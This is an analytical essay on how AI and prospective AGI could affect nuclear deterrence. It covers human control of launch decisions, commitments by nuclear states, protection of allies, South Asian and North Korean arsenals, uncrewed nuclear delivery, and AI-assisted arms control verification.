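In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for human judgement and may leave commanders choosing from a list of options generated by an algorithm. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear restraint. Horowitz and his co-authors argued in 2019 that faster analysis could give leaders more time. Both can be true, because faster warfare reduces the time available for a decision, while faster analysis leaves more of that time for judgement.

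When missiles are already in the air, their flight time sets the deadline for responding. The defender's software doesn't change that deadline, so faster analysis leaves the president more time to decide. Suppose the missiles will land in 30 minutes, officers need 10 minutes to detect and assess them, and an order takes 5 minutes to reach the launch crews. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If AI reduces detection and assessment to 2 minutes, the president has 23.

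In a conventional war, if one side can find and attack targets in minutes, the other has to react in minutes or keep losing forces. The side with faster analysis could use the time it saves to deliberate, but it will often prefer to attack more targets before the enemy can move them.

The American war against Iran is the best recent evidence. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to images and other data, to give senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. In an earlier US Army test, about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Cutting staff this much also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

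The war supports the early prediction that AI would speed up conventional fighting. It cannot show how that speed affects nuclear decisions, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed government in Iran's position could have used its own AI to learn sooner what was happening, but this would not have reassured it much if it learned that it was losing its launchers.

Governments that trust their submarines to survive an attack can gain time more simply, by waiting to retaliate. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the risk of miscalculation. This change could give leaders hours instead of minutes to decide, while even perfect warning software could add only a few minutes.

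### What governments have promised

In July 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised in a paper for a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The promise covers actions "critical to informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as those that carry it out. In November 2024, according to Horowitz, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. This agreement was between rivals, but it covered the advice leaders receive less fully than the 2022 paper did.

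Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan, that had made some form of this commitment by August 2026. North Korea and Israel had not. Horowitz expects North Korea to be the most tempted to automate, so the commitment may be needed most there.

These commitments are worth having because they rule out the most obvious kind of automatic launch system. A government that built one would have to break its word or hide it. The commitments also show that the early conclusion about launch has become official policy in most nuclear states, although researchers reached it when they were worried about much simpler software.

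These promises leave most uses of AI open. Suppose a model summarises the intelligence, estimates the chance that an attack is real, drafts three responses and recommends the second. The president reads the page and gives the order. Most of the promises have been kept because a person made the decision, but the AI may have determined nearly everything the president knew. The 2022 wording might apply, since these steps inform the decision, but it does not specify which steps are critical or whether an officer who approves a summary without checking it has exercised control.

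The list of options can matter as much as the recommendation. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their questions and allowed the answer "none of the above", the models gave it in 12 of 64 replies about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Those 14 replies all proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list. A leader who receives a list from an AI adviser could also miss a compromise that the list leaves out, and would have less time to think of one.

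Other international efforts address the people who use military AI as well as the weapons. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a 2023 declaration on military AI that calls on states to train people to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures to detect and correct that bias. But the declaration is about military AI in general, the UN talks are about weapons that select their own targets, and neither covers how a president should use a language model.

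In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to avoid reckless uses of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball, who supports the appeal, calls human control necessary but insufficient and complains that nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or ways to hold one another to account. He wants a formal commitment to effective human control, regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. He also suggests technical "firebreaks" that would stop an AI system from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation.

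A firebreak could block an action, such as changing a missile's target, but it could not easily block misleading advice. Audits would be more useful for advice, though no nuclear state is likely to let a rival read its leaders' briefings. A government could still test its own officers by planting errors in an AI adviser's recommendations during exercises, under realistic time pressure, and counting how many the officers caught. It would probably keep the result secret, because the result would show a rival how often it might fool those officers.

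## Early questions that work on AGI seldom takes up

Researchers who write about AGI have returned to many early arguments about sensors, speed and human control. They have written less about four other subjects from the early studies: promises to defend allies, rivalries beyond the United States, China and Russia, nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, and ways AI could make nuclear war less likely.

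Six well-known works make a reasonable sample: those by Hendrycks and colleagues, Goldstein and Salib, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Pimpale, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Each touches on at least one of the four subjects, though often briefly. An author who leaves a subject out may still accept the early view of it.

### Promises to defend allies

During the Cold War, the threat of all-out nuclear war protected the United States better than it protected Western Europe. Geist and Lohn explain that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe. If the Soviets had invaded, an American president without more limited options would have had to choose between giving in and starting a nuclear war that would destroy both countries. The United States therefore planned limited nuclear responses and built a huge arsenal to convince its allies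 that it would fight for them. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, thought a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that Europeans needed 95 percent to feel safe.

Geist and Lohn argued that AI could cause instability just by casting doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict. They thought promises to defend allies were especially vulnerable because some were already hard to believe. Suppose an attacker values an ally's territory at 4 and would lose 100 if the ally's protector retaliated. A 5 percent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss 5, which is enough to deter the attack. If AI halved that chance, the expected loss would fall to 2.5 and the attack would seem worthwhile. The protector itself would still be safe, because even if the chance that it would retaliate for an attack on its own territory fell from 90 to 45 percent, the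 attacker's expected loss would be 45.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival, but he accepts that it could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. Most American allies, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland, have no nuclear weapons of their own. AGI could therefore make an invasion of one of these allies more likely, even if the United States remained as safe from invasion as before.

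Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. A protector usually cares less about an ally than about itself, which puts it at a disadvantage. It can avoid bidding if its conventional forces can defend the ally. AGI could take that option away by giving the attacker better conventional forces. Fearon's example is Taiwan, where better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it would face the same choice between raising the nuclear risk and backing down.

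Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They do not discuss US treaty allies, although one, the Philippines, claims part of that sea. Pimpale's 2026 article suggests that a state able to disarm its rivals could credibly threaten to win almost any war, but does not consider what would happen to those rivals' allies.

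Other papers in the collection discuss allies mainly as partners in developing or governing AI. Mueller suggests that spreading AI facilities among allies would make the facilities harder to destroy, and that a multinational AI project might reassure China if China expected America's allies to have a moderating influence. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading AI states make some security guarantees conditional on following their rules for military AI. Conditional guarantees would give allies a reason to comply, but also a new reason to doubt that their protector would help them.

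AGI could also make promises to defend allies more believable. If the United States led in AI, it might be able to defend an ally without using nuclear weapons. The effect on allies therefore depends heavily on which country leads. Fearon concludes that governments have less reason to race for AGI if it cannot overturn nuclear deterrence. That conclusion is weaker for a government that cares about its allies, because losing the race could leave it unable to protect them even if its own deterrent survived.

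A government that feared rivals doubted its promise to defend an ally might automate part of its nuclear response to make the promise more credible. *Out of the Loop Again* points out that a state could gain credibility from such threats immediately, while some of the drawbacks, such as higher military spending by its rival, would appear only later. This might strongly tempt a leader in a crisis. But a machine programmed to respond to an attack on an ally could also respond to a false report of one.

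Allies could also build their own nuclear weapons, as France did partly because it doubted America's promise to defend it. Fearon thinks AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to acquire. If allies believed that AGI had weakened American protection, several could therefore become nuclear states, and their arsenals would at first be small and easy to attack.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

According to Geist and Lohn, six states had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union was the main enemy of the other five. Nine states have them now, and their rivalries overlap. India competes with both China and Pakistan, while China regards the United States, Russia and India as possible enemies. A weapon built for one rivalry can therefore destabilize another. For example, the United States wants to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, but Russia and China fear that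 the same technology could eventually find theirs.

A race to AGI could spread in the same way. If China responded to better American sensors by building more warheads, India might enlarge its own arsenal, and Pakistan might then respond to India. This could happen even if neither India nor Pakistan had advanced AI.

The gap between the leading AI powers could also affect South Asia more directly. If the United States were far ahead and shared its analysis of satellite images with India, India might find Pakistani launchers it could not have found alone. Pakistan might not know how much India had received and assume the worst. India would have the same problem if China took the lead and helped Pakistan.

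Small arsenals are especially vulnerable to this kind of help. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon would have an 82 percent chance of destroying all the weapons in an arsenal of 20, but only a 13 percent chance with an arsenal of 200. An AI system that posed little threat to Russia might therefore seriously threaten a smaller nuclear power.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are a partial exception to this neglect, since they warn that hasty measures to protect an arsenal could be particularly dangerous in India and Pakistan. Fearon lists Kashmir among the disputes that could lead to nuclear war, but gives much more attention to North Korea. He expects North Korea's weapons to keep deterring an invasion without a powerful ally's help, even if AGI makes its enemies vastly richer.

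His argument assumes that enough North Korean weapons would survive an attack. North Korea is one of the states where that is most doubtful, though it is a reasonable assumption for a country with many submarines in the open ocean. If AGI ever made a disarming strike possible, it would probably do so against a small arsenal first. If such a strike succeeded, the Russian and Chinese governments might fear that the same methods would work against them, even though the success would not prove it.

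Efforts to control AI could make a nuclear-armed state that lags in the technology feel less secure. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states", which would presumably include North Korea. This could help prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also leave a nuclear-armed government further behind in the technology it might need to hide its missiles. Horowitz and his co-authors expected states in that position to take the greatest risks with automation, so it might be safer to combine chip restrictions with assurances that nobody is planning a disarming strike.

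Vaynman and Volpe's plan has a similar difficulty. They want a small group of leading AI powers to set rules for themselves and stricter ones for everyone else, citing the success of nuclear non-proliferation. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also has different rules for different states, and India and Pakistan never joined it, while North Korea left. The states with the most vulnerable arsenals might be the least willing to accept a second agreement of this kind.

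A regional war could change the balance between the superpowers. Pimpale lists the nuclear taboo, leaders' strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons, as one of six obstacles to a disarming strike. His article does not discuss India or Pakistan, but participants in RAND's 2017 workshop considered a war in which Pakistan broke the taboo by using tactical nuclear weapons and India withdrew. If other leaders saw that nuclear use had worked, an American or Chinese president might become more willing to consider it, which would weaken one obstacle to a disarming strike without any progress in AI.

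### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Observers disagreed from the start about Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which the early studies called Status-6. Geist and Lohn thought Russia probably designed it as a last resort, to make sure it could retaliate even if American missile defences stopped everything else. Many Western observers saw a doomsday weapon meant to spread radioactive fallout. Horowitz and his co-authors were more concerned that Russia might be unable to recall it.

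The weapon's speed supports the view that it was meant for retaliation. The slide shown on Russian television gave it a range of up to 10,000 kilometres, and Geist and Lohn estimated its speed at perhaps 100 kilometres per hour. At that speed, it would need just over four days to travel its full range. It would therefore be a poor choice for a surprise attack on missiles that can launch within minutes, but it could still strike an enemy four days after that enemy had destroyed Moscow.

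Better AI could help the vehicle navigate and detect faults during those four days, but it could not determine that the war had ended if no message got through. Poseidon can therefore be useful to Russia as insurance and still endanger everyone, including Russia.

Poseidon has already influenced the argument about AGI, although experts still disagreed in 2026 about whether the weapon existed. Fearon uses it as an example of how a state could get around even perfect missile defence. Other states might release underwater drones near ports or smuggle small bombs into enemy cities. He also mentions suggestions that Russia might hide Poseidon on the seabed in advance, which would remove most of the travel time and weaken the case that the weapon is useful only for retaliation.

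Fearon is probably right that a determined state could find some way to deliver a nuclear weapon. But deterrence would be much less reassuring if it survived AGI only because states hid bombs on the seabed or in foreign cities. If a state kept 30 nuclear-armed drones at sea for 20 years, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of going missing, the state would have about a 45 percent chance of losing at least one. Even if a lost drone didn't explode, another government might find it and think an attack had begun.

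States might be able to protect their weapons while keeping human crews. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies could not hunt them. But a lake is a much smaller area to search or bombard than an ocean, and Lake Qinghai is shallow. The idea is still worth studying because a crew can question an order or report a malfunction.

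Pimpale discusses using underwater drones to track submarines, but not to deliver nuclear weapons. Delivery matters for his argument too, because if AI makes drones cheap enough to track a submarine fleet, it may also make them cheap enough for the threatened state to arm with nuclear warheads. The attacker would then need to defend its coasts as well as its airspace, since interceptors in orbit cannot stop a torpedo, even if they cost only $100,000 each. *Against racing to AGI* considers autonomous weapons that attack nuclear forces, but not ones that carry nuclear warheads.

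### AI as an inspector

Geist and Lohn also described ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. One group at the RAND workshops suggested that a future AI could monitor compliance with an arms control treaty and judge violations without human involvement.

General models make the monitoring more practical, since one system could compare satellite images, shipping records and inspectors' reports. But it would be a mistake to let that system decide by itself whether a violation has occurred. Suppose it examines 10,000 events a year, ten of which are real violations, and classifies 99 percent of both violations and innocent events correctly. It would flag about ten violations and 100 innocent events, so only about one alert in eleven would be correct. People would need to investigate before one government accused another of cheating.

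An AI that can confirm from satellite images how many mobile launchers a state has may also help an enemy find and attack them. States could reduce this danger by presenting a few launchers at a time for inspection, which would confirm the total without revealing where the rest were.

AI will probably be more useful for verifying agreements about nuclear weapons than agreements about AI, because close inspection of AI could expose military and commercial secrets. But an inspector can examine a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces, as Vaynman and Volpe explain. *Against racing to AGI* likewise treats checking compliance without revealing sensitive information as a central research problem.

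RAND's participants discussed this problem in 2017. Some of the AI researchers thought controls might be possible because few factories made the necessary chips, but many other participants were sceptical. Brundage developed a similar idea in 2025. He wants states to account for how they use their computing power and to reduce the part they can't explain, which he calls "dark compute". If a state had a million advanced chips and could show what 950,000 were doing, inspectors could concentrate on the other 50,000. He also wants researchers to use AI to help verify agreements, so that faster AI progress would improve inspections as well as weapons.

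Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. The first two limits would be much easier to check, because other states can watch satellite launches but cannot easily tell what a data centre is doing. This supports another suggestion from the 2017 workshops, that states might control the sensors needed to find nuclear weapons even if they could not control the AI.

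A more ambitious proposal would use the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that hardware could help a state guarantee that its AI development would not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power changed. Brundage describes how special hardware might confirm that an AI system was following certain rules without revealing everything about the system. The rules would be hard to write. Even if they clearly banned tracking submarines, a model of ocean currents built for climate research might help a navy find them.

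Verification can change whether restraint is worth the risk. In the final version of their model of the race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because cooperation could reduce the chance of war. With the other values unchanged, holding back becomes the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in three, even if neither country's choice influences the other's. Inspections could give each country reason to believe the chance is that high.

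### Shared forecasts and smaller arsenals

Kreps's own paper makes a proposal close to the early idea of radical transparency, in which a state gives its rival a copy of its AI adviser. She argues that crises often escalate because governments misread each other, and that AGI could help them predict how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade. Governments and companies would build their own simulations but agree on common ways to test them and present the results, without having to reveal the systems themselves.

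This avoids one danger of radical transparency, since a rival could not study a copy of the adviser to learn exactly how far it could go. But it also provides less reassurance, because a government could show its rival one forecast and rely on another. Kreps recognises that some states might prefer secrecy, such as a Chinese government that hoped to gain an advantage in predicting crises.

She sees value in different systems reaching similar forecasts, because rivals would then have similar expectations about a move's consequences. This would help if both sides correctly saw a blockade as dangerous, but do harm if both systems' forecasts wrongly showed it to be safe. Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell good forecasts from misleading ones without real data to test them on. Geist and Lohn warned that even a good forecast could cause trouble, because an aggressive state might take more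 risks if it thought it could predict when its rival would respond.

*Against racing to AGI* mentions in a footnote that AI could reduce the risk of war if it made more reliable or rational recommendations than people. Any overall estimate of AGI's effect has to include such benefits. If AGI doubled the annual risk of nuclear war by threatening hidden weapons, but also halved it by improving warning and advice, the annual risk would stay the same.

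In the 2018 paper's most hopeful scenario, AI would improve intelligence gathering and make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. The United States could share that intelligence with its allies. If they felt safer, the United States might need fewer nuclear weapons to reassure them. A smaller American arsenal would look less threatening to Russia and China, which might reduce the risk further.

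Geist and Lohn thought this would work only if all sides had similar access to intelligence, had peaceful intentions and were right to trust their systems. General AI could provide much better intelligence than they had in mind. But a race that left one country far ahead would remove the similar access their plan requires. The country behind might see the same intelligence system as a way to find its missiles, and respond by building more missiles.
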